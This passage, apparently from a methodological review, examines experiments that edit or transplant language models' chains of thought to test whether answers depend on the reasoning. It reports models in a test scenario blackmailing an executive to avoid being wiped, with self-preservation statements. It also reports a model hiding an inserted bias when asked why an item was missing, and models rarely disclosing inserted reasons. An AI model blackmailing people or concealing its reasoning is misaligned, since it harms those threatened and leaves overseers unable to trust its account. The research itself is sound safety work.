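The design also mixes prefix forcing with re-prompting. The altered chain is in the assistant's turn, and in the mistake and paraphrasing tests the model continues it there. A new user turn then asks, "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" Lanham and colleagues supplied the start of the model's reply, up to the opening bracket before the option letter. The model therefore answers a new question from the user, with the chain in an earlier message. "All of the above" includes the original question as well as the chain, which could encourage the model to reconsider.

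### What later experiments changed

Jia and Mu removed the extra answer turn because, they reasoned, it lets the model work out the answer again from the question. They altered one step, deleted the rest of the chain and had the model continue to its answer within the same turn. Their concern is weaker for Lanham and colleagues' design, where the model could only write a letter, than for one that invites a full reply. The model could still solve the problem afresh within the same turn, because the question remains in the sequence.

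Jia and Mu started with 7,691 chains that had at least three steps and led to a correct answer. They inserted errors a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, they changed numbers or swapped operations. On the other tasks they used verbal errors, such as a confident claim for a wrong option or a false argument against the right one. The table gives results for Google's Gemma 2 9B. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

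| Task | Baseline accuracy | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between silent bypass and self-correction is unreliable. Another language model assigned these labels, and changing its instructions changed the share of silent bypass among the recovered answers from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators judged many of the answers it had labeled self-correction to be silent bypass. The error propagation column is more reliable because it depends mainly on whether the final answer was wrong. But the annotators reclassified 40% of one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases from error propagation to silent bypass, so the 40.9% error propagation rate may be too high.

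Error propagation rises as baseline accuracy falls, in line with Lanham and colleagues' results. Jia and Mu tested whether the type of error could explain this pattern. With the same verbal errors on both tasks, the propagation rate was 12 to 24 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU. With numerical errors, the rate was 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, 16 times the rate on GSM8K. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error.

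That second figure seems too low for at least one task. On the same multi-step arithmetic problems, verbal errors led to wrong answers no more than about 24% of the time, compared with 64.5% for numerical errors. A model may not follow a confident claim about the answer but still use a wrong number in the rest of a calculation. The table also gives raw rates. A model that gets 42% of the questions wrong at baseline will sometimes go wrong when it continues from an unedited step too, so a higher rate of ordinary errors could account for part of the increase. It probably does not account for all of it, because words found only in the inserted error reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that bypassed the error.

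*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) kept the basic tests but chose the target in advance. It sampled 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task, then replaced the chain with an ellipsis in one test and edited it to imply the opposite answer in the other. With 50 samples, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 7 points, which is small enough to detect large effects but too large to compare similar models.

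### A decision inserted into the thinking block

Hao and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models and to questions with no correct answer. Their 50 requests covered lists of people, companies, works of art and consumer goods, each with one item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein in a list of scientists. They inserted a statement that the model would leave this item out, giving either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudo-scientific groups. The model then continued its reasoning freely and wrote the list.

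The researchers sampled each of three open models 100 times per request under three conditions: no insertion, the absurd reason and the mild reason. This produced 45,000 lists in total. The table shows how often the expected item appeared.

| Model | No insertion | Absurd reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

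The target here is a list without the expected item, so the adoption rate is 100% minus the figure in the table. That rate is 73.6% for R1 with the absurd reason. Without an insertion, almost every list included the item, so the noise floor is below 1% and sampling noise cannot explain the result. The smallest fall in the table is 56 points, for R1 with the mild reason, although the paper's text gives a range of 73 to 92. R1's results also varied between requests, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points.

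The effect did not depend on the length of the list. In a smaller test with ten requests, the absurd reason reduced the item's presence by 78 points in lists of three, 86 in lists of five and 70 in lists of eight. The mild reason reduced it by 56, 63 and 48 points.

Hao and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces causally shape what the models produce. Their experiment shows that text in the thinking block can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the answer depends on an argument. The inserted text states the conclusion in the first person ("I must avoid Einstein"), so the model can carry it out without having to infer it from reasons. In the train example, by contrast, a false conversion of 85 minutes changes the answer only if the model uses it in the next calculation.

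The results suggest that the stated decision caused most of the effect. If the models had weighed the reasons, the mild one should have had more effect than hatred of humans. For Qwen3-235B, the two reasons had almost the same effect, and for the other two models the absurd reason worked better. The absurd version also repeats the instruction at the end ("NO Einstein"), which may explain its advantage. Hao and colleagues then softened the absurd version but kept the decision ("I don't really like humans. Better to skip" the item), and the item's presence fell by about as much as before.

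Two further conditions would separate the effect of the decision from that of the argument. One would insert only the reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups have misused Einstein's name, and the other would insert only the decision to remove him. If the decision alone removed Einstein from the answer and the reason alone did not, the experiment would mainly have measured whether the model follows a stated plan. That would still matter for monitoring a model's reasoning, since real chains of thought also contain plans, but it would not show that the model's conclusions depend on the arguments it writes.

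The choice of questions may also have made the models easier to influence. Hao and colleagues chose subjective lists so that facts would not constrain the answer. A list of great scientists without Einstein is odd but not incorrect, whereas an answer that a train arrives at 11:15 contradicts the question. Adoption rates from these lists are therefore not reliable estimates for mathematics or factual questions.

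### Whether the models disclosed the inserted reason

After the model gave its list, Hao and colleagues asked why the expected item was missing. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

In a control, the inserted reason was an obvious fact. For the scientists, the inserted text said the list should leave out Newton because he lived before the 20th century, and the follow-up question was about Newton.

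| Model | Absurd reason | Mild reason | Factual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% | 95.2% |

The control shows that the judge recognises a disclosed reason, but not that the models can normally report text inserted into their thinking. Any capable model would explain Newton's absence by his dates, even if no one had inserted that explanation, and Newton would not have been on the list anyway. A better control would use a harmless but arbitrary reason that the model would be unlikely to invent, such as a decision to leave out anyone whose surname begins with E.

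Disclosure rates were similarly low for two variants of the absurd reason. They ranged from 3.1% to 19.2% with softer wording, and from 2.8% to 19.6% when a stated wish to deceive humans replaced the hatred. The aggressive tone and the hateful content therefore do not explain the low rates. The difference between the absurd and mild reasons suggests that models are less likely to repeat a reason that would look bad, although rates for the mild reason varied widely, from 14.2% to 70.9%.

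Hao and colleagues print two full exchanges with R1 that look like deliberate concealment. In one, the model's reasoning after the follow-up question includes "I can't reveal that irrational bias" and plans an academic explanation instead. But in both exchanges, the system message says that the thinking section is private and that the user cannot see it without permission. The inserted text adds that leaving Einstein out is the model's own decision, not the user's request. Together, these texts gave R1 a motive and a reason to keep it private, and R1 continued in that role. One reply counted as disclosure also calls the thinking section private, so the main experiment may have used a similar system message. If so, that instruction partly explains the low rates.

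The same exchanges show a problem with scoring. In both, Einstein is missing from the five numbered entries but appears below them, once as an honourable mention and once in a note on omissions. A simple search for his name would count these lists as including him and understate the effect of the insertion. The follow-up question, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in the list?", is also slightly misleading, and R1 begins one reply by pointing out that he was among the honourable mentions.

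### Reasoning transplanted from another decision

Experimenters can take the inserted text from the same model's reasoning about a different problem instead of writing it themselves, so that it sounds like the model and contains no intention announced by the experimenter. In the grid task, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision, A, with the start of the reasoning chain from another, B, in which the model had moved in a different direction. They cut B's chain at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and forced an answer. They used 396 of these mismatched pairs and 396 congruent controls, in which the prompt and reasoning matched.

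At all three cut points, the model gave the direction that belonged to the transplanted reasoning an average probability between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the direction that belonged to the prompt. At the 90% cut, the model's top choice followed the reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched pairs and 98.5% of controls. The reasoning therefore usually had more influence than the prompt, but the lower rate in mismatched pairs shows that the conflict between them still had an effect. Since the model had no room to write a correction, this difference probably reflects the direct path from the prompt to the answer.

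Text from a late cut may already contain the chosen direction, which the model could simply repeat. This is less likely at the 10% cut, because the first mention of a possible move came 30% of the way through the median chain. The result at that cut is surprisingly strong, though, since the average probability of the eventual direction in ordinary chains was only 0.35 over the first tenth, even with the matching prompt. The transplanted chains may have come from unusually clear decisions. The model also tends to favour moving right before it has reasoned at all, which would inflate the result if many of the B decisions were to move right. Comparing the probability of B's direction with and without the transplanted text, using A's prompt in both cases, would reveal any such bias.

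It is also unclear which part of the transplanted text the model relied on. In ordinary chains, 68% of the sentences before the preferred direction settled described the grid, such as where the agent was or which squares were blocked. Transplanted sentences of this kind misdescribe the model's situation. The model may have used that description instead of the grid in the prompt, then chosen a sensible move for the wrong position. The answer would still depend on the written chain, but more for facts about the problem than for the steps of an argument.

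Okcu and colleagues also tested inserting a single sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. This sentence switched the forced answer to the second choice every time when the probability of the model's eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A similar neutral sentence that named no direction changed the answer in 9.6% of cases, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered far more than the interruption. Like the text about Einstein, however, the sentence favoring the second choice states a conclusion without arguing for it.

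## What distorts a prefix-forcing result

A low flip rate after prefix forcing does not always mean that a model ignores its own reasoning. The model may depend on its own chain but treat inserted text differently, for one of these reasons:

- The text is *off-policy*. The model would be unlikely to write it at that point, so it fits badly with the reasoning around it, and the model carries on as before.
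- The model notices that the text is wrong or out of place and openly rejects it.
- The model repairs the inserted error during free continuation.

Suppose a model follows its own mistakes to a wrong answer on 80% of questions. When an experimenter inserts similar mistakes, the model ignores or rejects them on 30% of questions and corrects half of the rest. If these events are independent, the excess flip rate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. Another model might follow its own mistakes on only 28% of questions and treat inserted text exactly like its own. Both models would get the same score, although the first depends on its reasoning far more.

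Repair distorts the result only if the model corrects inserted errors more often than its own. If it corrects both equally often, a low flip rate reflects how the model normally works, because its own errors seldom reach the answer either.

### Inserted sentences in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues compared off-policy text with *on-policy* text, which the model could plausibly have written given the reasoning so far. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. The company's emails reveal that an executive named Kyle will wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. A second scenario involved whistleblowing.

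The researchers inserted a sentence that might interrupt the model's plan, for instance by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' chains, or taken from the same model's chains in other runs. For the on-policy version, the model generated candidate sentences at the exact point of insertion, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

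The off-policy sentences had small effects on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, most of them close to zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, with reductions of up to 100%. Macar and colleagues first inserted sentences at the five most influential positions in each chain, then found a similar pattern at random positions. Sentences that the same model had written in other runs did no better than handwritten ones, so inserted text has to fit its context as well as come from the same model.

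The immediate effects differed much less. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it and sorted the results into three groups. In the "acknowledged" group, the model referred to the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

| Scenario and immediate effect | Handwritten | Another model | Same model, other run | Resampled on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
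| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones but barely affected the outcome. The models may have returned to the original plan later or switched to another harmful one. In one printed example, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to stop thinking about Kyle's passcode and consider using his affair against him. That counts as a change of plan, but it makes blackmail no less likely. The table also lacks a control without an insertion.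 Reasoning models often change direction within a sentence or two, so some of these changes would have happened anyway.

Mathematics problems gave a different result. Handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled sentences, and they changed the plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). Resampled sentences still scored slightly higher on a separate measure of the size of the effect, at 3.84 out of 5 against 3.49. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a comment on strategy does. Many insertion tests use mathematics, so the blackmail result is weak evidence that handwritten text makes those tests understate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

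### Ideas that return after removal

An experimenter who removes a sentence faces a similar problem, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. The removal then seems to have no effect even if the idea matters. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to intervene before an idea stays away, and call this number its *resilience*:

1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and let the model continue.
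2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the chain before the new sentence and resample again.
4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, and count the rounds.

They then measure the importance of the idea using only continuations in which it never comes back. If S is the original sentence and A is the outcome, the importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

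D_KL[p(A | nothing similar to S appears) ‖ p(A | S present)]

Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models tested. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes/no outcome near 50%, that is a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Inserting extra self-preservation statements had almost no effect either, whether or not they were on-policy. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail.

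This does not rule out a self-preservation motive. The prompt tells Alex to consider what the situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so the motive could influence the decision directly, without appearing in the chain. Macar and colleagues also caution that the model's internal representations may not match what it writes.

The filter probably exaggerates the high importance measured for planning sentences. It keeps only continuations that never mention a plan to blackmail, and these will rarely end in blackmail, whatever made the model drop the plan. The filter is a smaller problem for the self-preservation result, since the measured effect is tiny even with that bias.

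### Biased reasoning that fits its context

Macar and colleagues also tested whether a model would reject subtly biased reasoning. The hint was a professor's opinion favouring a wrong answer. For each of their 40 hint-sensitive questions, they took a chain that the model had written with the hint and that reached the hinted answer without mentioning it. They truncated the chain after each sentence, put each partial chain into the thinking block after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

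The longer the transplanted text, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The model did not immediately backtrack, even though nothing in the new prompt favoured the wrong answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint.

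The model may have accepted these chains because it had generated them for the same question and because each partial chain was coherent from its first sentence. But the researchers also chose chains that had reached the hinted answer. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might have had a similar effect, and transplanting them would show how much of the effect came from the hint. As in the grid experiment, the model may also have copied an answer stated late in the chain.

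### Whether models notice edited reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open reasoning models whether someone had modified their chains. They modified half of the chains, so a guess would be right 50% of the time, and warned the models that modification was possible. In one version, the model received a finished chain and gave its verdict in the reply. In another, it received a partial chain and had to mention any modification while continuing to reason.

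The models' accuracy at detecting changes to their own chains was usually only slightly above 50%, and often not significantly so. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when Napa and colleagues had deleted the second half of the chain. Without a warning, the models performed at chance. They detected changes to other models' chains about as well, so they seem to notice general oddities in reasoning rather than departures from their own style.

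The type of edit mattered more when Napa and colleagues told the models that a step had changed and asked which one. The models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. Their accuracy was in the low single digits for a deleted or paraphrased step. In a separate detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning.

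If a model cannot detect these edits even after a warning, open suspicion of tampering is unlikely to explain many low flip rates. A plausible mistake, such as 1 hour 35 minutes in the train example, should be harder to spot than an irrelevant paragraph. But the test only measures what models report, and a model could give edited text less weight without reporting it. The results also may not apply to the leading proprietary models. Napa and colleagues could not test those because the companies' interfaces do not let researchers insert text into the chain of thought.

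A model can also reject inserted text without suspecting that someone else wrote it. After a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution appeared in its work on a number problem, one model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and returned to the problem without mentioning tampering.

### Doubt and recovery

That example comes from the largest of these studies, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata's *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic questions, using only questions that every model had answered correctly. They cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length and applied seven types of edit at each point. The edits included a correct step by another model, random characters, false facts and the opening of an unrelated chain. The original model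 then continued the edited chain eight times. A question counted as "majority-robust" if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

Most models came close to a perfect score. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Early edits lowered scores more than late ones. When the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with room to reason between them, the two strongest models still scored above 99%.

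However, majority robustness hides many individual flips. If each of eight continuations independently has a 20% chance of ending in a wrong answer, at least five will still be correct 94% of the time. The questions also make recovery easier, because every model could already solve them.

Von Recum and colleagues classified the 20 sentences after each edit and found that the share expressing doubt rose sharply from a baseline of 15.3%, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt rose least after harmless edits, and it was slightly more common in chains that went on to reach the correct answer. To test whether doubt causes recovery, they added the word "Wait" after each edit. The table shows the effect on the logic questions for edits at the 10% point, averaged over the models. It also shows the median change in chain length after each edit across the nine models.

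| Edit | Median change in length | Gain in majority robustness from "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | 0.6 points |
| Wrong step | +16% | 0.9 points |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | 1.1 points |
| Random characters | +18% | 2.2 points |
| Opening of an unrelated chain | +35% | 20.5 points |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | 3.2 points |
| Paraphrase of the whole chain so far | −37% | 3.0 points |

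Adding "Wait" helped a lot when the model had started on an unrelated problem, so prompting doubt can cause recovery. It made little difference after wrong steps, perhaps because most models already recovered from them without it.

Some of the added length comes from something other than repair. Chains from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus became more than four times as long after every type of edit, including a correct step that needed no repair. Stopping and restarting the chain probably caused most of that increase. Restarting an unedited chain would measure this effect.

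Paraphrasing, by contrast, reduced doubt. A language model rewrote the chain up to the cut in a more assertive style, and only 7.6% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, even though the paraphrase was supposed to preserve the meaning. So off-policy wording can also raise the flip rate by removing the style of reasoning that helps a model catch errors.

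### Repairs that leave the error in the chain

Models can also repair an error without writing a correction in the thinking block. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking blocks of four open models. On school mathematics problems, three smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1 ended the thinking block with a wrong result but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. In one example, the thinking block ends with $20, and the model then replies $18. Explicit corrections appeared in fewer than 6% of cases.

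An experimenter who read only the final answers would count none of these cases as flips. Counting the conclusions of the thinking blocks would give a flip rate of at least 55%. The low flip rate in the final answers would correctly show that the reply does not simply repeat the block's conclusion, but it would not measure how strongly the inserted error affected the reasoning inside the block.

Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors in the school problems and 81.9% of those in a harder set. It silently repaired another 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

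Phan and colleagues attribute the silent repairs to a hidden ability to detect errors. The model could instead have solved the problem again while writing its reply. They tested this by hiding the question, and the pattern persisted. But the damaged chain may still have contained enough of the original problem for the model to solve it. The pattern also appeared on newly written problems, so the models were not just recalling memorised answers.

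The models silently repaired their own mistakes much less often than inserted ones. On the school problems, a wrong conclusion was followed by a correct answer on at most 1.9% of all questions. This understates the repair rate, because the total includes questions on which the reasoning was correct. Of the three R1-based models' chains that reached a wrong conclusion, about 7% to 11% led to a correct answer, which is still far below the rate for inserted errors.

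Part of the gap probably comes from differences in question difficulty. Models tend to make their own mistakes on questions that are hard for them, while the experimenters inserted errors on many questions the models could easily solve. An experimenter could separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the error's source by inserting a model's own past mistakes and hand-made errors on the same questions.

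The type of error may also affect the result. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that models mostly correct themselves after an explicit error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. A false sum is easy to catch this way, but a misreading of the question may never produce a contradiction, so the model may be less likely to correct it.

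*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) suggests that models are poor at finding their own mistakes but can respond to an outside warning. Four models without specialised reasoning training solved fewer than 40% of problems even after being told where the error was. Inserted expressions of uncertainty, written as percentages, still moved them away from wrong paths. Obvious insertions might act as a similar warning and prompt more checking than the model's own errors do.

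### Why handwritten text had large effects in one study and small effects in another

Hao and colleagues also inserted handwritten text, yet theirs removed the expected item from most lists. Macar and colleagues' handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. Both groups used versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B in their papers, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The experiments differ in several other ways:

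| | Hao and colleagues | Macar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A subjective list of five items | A decision based on a long set of emails |
| Wording | A decision about a named item ("I must avoid Einstein") | Often a general comment ("Actually, I'm not sure about this") |
| Position | The start of the thinking block | The middle of a chain that had already led to blackmail |
| Outcome measure | Whether one item appears | How often the model chooses blackmail or whistleblowing |

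The wording probably matters most. "I'm not sure", unlike "I must avoid Einstein", gives the model no decision to carry out, so the model can express doubt and then return to its plan. The grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues supports this explanation. Their inserted sentence was also off-policy, but it named a specific move and usually changed the answer.

The position of the inserted text may widen the gap. At the start of the thinking block, only the question precedes it. In the middle of a blackmail chain, the model may already have identified the affair as leverage and begun to plan around it. Inserting one sentence of doubt doesn't remove that earlier reasoning, which can still influence the answer.

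The task and the outcome measure also make a large effect more likely in the list experiment, because the model only had to replace one item in a subjective list. In the blackmail experiment, by contrast, a model could change its plan completely and still threaten Kyle.

Neither study isolates these factors. An experimenter could insert a clear decision not to use the affair into the blackmail chains, and a vague doubt about Einstein into the list task. If wording is the main cause, the decision should have a large effect even in the middle of the chain, and the doubt should have little effect even at the start. Off-policy text can be effective. In steering experiments from 2026, fixed phrases inserted at random points often changed a model's final behaviour more than resampling did.

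### Remedies and what they cost

Resampling is the most direct way to get on-policy text. The experimenter lets the model write many next sentences and keeps those with the required content. This takes a lot of computation. Testing each sentence of a 50-sentence chain with 100 continuations requires 5,000 continuations, and testing 20 such chains requires 100,000. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of their method.

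Resampling is especially inefficient when the experiment needs a particular mistake. If a model writes that 85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes once in 500 attempts, the experimenter needs 500 samples on average to get one usable sentence. On some questions the model will never make the mistake, and these drop out of the experiment. The model is prone to error on the questions that remain, so it may also rely more on its written reasoning or give less stable answers there. A flip rate measured on these questions can't be generalized to the full set.

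The filter can also change the content of the inserted text. One resampled sentence from the blackmail experiment, "However, that's speculative", refers to a plan the model has just described, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" is much vaguer. The resampled sentence could have a larger effect partly because it is more specific, not only because it is on-policy. Researchers can limit these problems by publishing how many questions and candidate sentences passed the filter. They should also run the control arm on the questions that passed and compare on-policy and off-policy text that makes the same claim.

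Reusing the model's own text from an earlier run takes less work, since one wrong chain can supply many partial chains. The reused text works best when it is a continuous passage from the start of a chain on the same question. A single sentence from another run may fit no better than handwritten text. The experimenter also needs runs that ended in the target answer, and getting them may require a misleading hint. Choosing chains by their ending introduces another kind of selection.

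In a paraphrase control, the experimenter rewrites the original correct step in the style of the false one and inserts it at the same point. This adds another arm to the experiment, and someone has to check that the meaning is unchanged. Paraphrasing the whole chain is a poor control because von Recum and colleagues found that this alone reduces doubt and accuracy. Rewriting only the step that the experiment changes keeps the two arms more comparable.

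Cutting a chain at several points shows whether the model's ability to recover changes along it. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took chains in which Qwen3-4B had failed a competition mathematics problem, cut each at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the examples it presents, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. Some early cuts may have come before the first mistake, so success from them doesn't necessarily show that the model recovered from an error.

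Von Recum and colleagues found that early edits did the most damage, which seems to contradict this. But their chains were originally correct, so a late edit came after a lot of correct work that could help the model recover. In the failed chains, a late cut preserved more of the mistaken reasoning. The effect of a cut therefore depends on how much correct reasoning comes before it, and a single cut in the middle can mislead for either kind of chain.

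Each extra cut point requires more continuations. Seven edits at five cut points, with eight continuations each, come to 280 continuations per question for one model, and von Recum and colleagues generated 2.9 million chains in total. When compute is limited, cutting fewer questions at an early, a middle and a late point would show more about recovery than cutting many questions at a single point, although the estimate for each point would be less precise.

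## Re-prompting: procedure, findings and distortions

Re-prompting, like prefix forcing, starts with a saved chain of thought, but the experimenter gives it to the model as input in a new conversation. This doesn't require an open assistant turn, so the method works with any model that accepts a message. The disadvantage is that the result also depends on how the model treats reasoning that somebody shows it.

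### From a saved chain to a new prompt

For the train question, the procedure has six steps:

1. Ask the question and save the chain and the baseline answer, 11:05.
2. Edit the chain. Changing 25 minutes to 35 and carrying the error through gives a chain that ends in 11:15.
3. Open a new conversation and put the question, the options and the edited chain in the user's message.
4. State who wrote the reasoning, or leave that open.
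5. Ask for an answer, with or without fresh reasoning.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the unedited chain as the control arm.

The conversation has to be new because the old one contains the correct chain and answer. If the model could see them, the experiment would also test whether it keeps its earlier answer.

Step 4 allows several versions. The last column of this table lists plausible reactions, not measured ones.

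| Stated author | Possible wording | What the wording may encourage |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | "You wrote this reasoning earlier." | Consistency with earlier work |
| Another model | "Another AI system wrote this reasoning." | Checking, or deference to a stronger system |
| The user | "This is how I worked it out." | Agreement with the user, or a polite correction |
| Nobody | "Reasoning:" | Use of the text as given information |

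The experimenter also decides how much of the chain to include. A complete chain ends with its conclusion, so the model can answer without following any of the steps. If the chain stops after "85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes", the model has to add the journey time itself, and an answer of 11:15 suggests that it used the false figure.

The last choice is whether the model must answer at once or may reason again first. If it reasons again, its answer comes from a new chain, which may not use the inserted text. The baseline answer should come from the same format. A model that reasons at baseline but writes only a letter after the insertion will get some questions wrong because it could not reason first, whatever the inserted text contains.

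### What closed models allow

Researchers often use re-prompting because they have no other option. Several companies offer their strongest models only through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the company's servers) and restrict access to the chain of thought.

The restrictions are clearest for Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the full chain comes back only in encrypted form. Models from Claude 4.6 onwards also reject any request that ends with a pre-written assistant turn. Earlier models accept such requests only when thinking is off.

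Developers cannot edit the encrypted reasoning and send it back either. The thinking blocks in the latest assistant message must match what the model generated, and newer models also check the text that came before each block. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, applies this check to every account. If a developer changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back a later thinking block, the request fails. An Anthropic support article describes a setting that drops the affected blocks, which lets the request go through, but the model no longer receives that reasoning.

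OpenAI and Google had similar limits in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that reasoning tokens are not visible through the API. OpenAI does show the raw chain of thought of its open gpt-oss models, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers that its hosted models will not offer this for now. Google's Gemini models return encrypted "thought signatures", which developers must send back to preserve the full context, according to Google's *Thought signatures*. Google rejects requests that lack the required signatures, even at the lowest thinking level. A readable summary is optional, according to Google's Korean-language guide *Gemini가 생각 중*.

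An outside researcher therefore has no raw chain to edit for these companies' hosted models. Re-prompting is still possible, but the researcher has to insert a summary of the chain, reasoning from the model's visible reply, or a chain from another model. A summary may leave out the step the researcher wanted to corrupt. Steps in a visible reply may differ from the hidden chain, and Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning.

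The researcher may also be unable to stop the model from reasoning again. Developers cannot turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, although either model may skip it on simple requests. A prompt that asks for only a letter could therefore still produce hidden reasoning. Both models also run only at the default temperature, so the researcher cannot set it to 0 and needs repeated runs to estimate the noise floor.

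A hybrid design may still be possible, because Anthropic's ban applies only to the final assistant turn. A researcher could put the altered chain in an earlier assistant message as ordinary reply text, much as Lanham and colleagues did, as long as the model writes its whole answer itself.

### Three rates from two placements

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used both placements in 2023 when comparing three ways of making a model reason. The first was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model split the question into subquestions and answered them all in one context. In the third, *factored decomposition*, the model answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then received the collected answers. The researchers tested these methods on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tasks and corrupted each piece of reasoning at three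 random steps.

| Method | Turn containing the reasoning | Answers changed by a mistake | Truncation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | Earlier assistant turn | 9.6% | 10.8 | 86.0% |
| Decomposition in one context | Earlier assistant turn | 28.7% | 11.7 | 85.6% |
| Factored decomposition | User's turn, with the question | 33.6% | 20.5 | 81.8% |

The truncation score is an area over the curve, so a higher score means that removing reasoning changed more answers. Only factored decomposition used a full re-prompting design. The other two methods followed Lanham and colleagues in putting the reasoning in the assistant's turn and asking for an answer in a new user message. For all three methods, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply.

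Placement cannot explain the rise from 9.6% to 28.7%, because both methods put the reasoning in the same turn. The subquestion format or more variable answers must account for it. Placement could explain some or all of the further rise to 33.6%, and of the much larger rise in the truncation score. For example, a model may treat subanswers in the user's message as established facts and rely on them more than on its own earlier reasoning. Testing the same subquestions and answers in the user's turn and, separately, in the model's turn would check this.

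When the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A), Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that accuracy with an ordinary chain of thought fell by 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 in an earlier study by Turpin and colleagues. They considered placement as one explanation, because they had split the examples between user and assistant turns, while the earlier study had put them in the user's turn. They thought the difference in questions mattered more, since half of their own tasks had only two options.

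### Reasoning from another model

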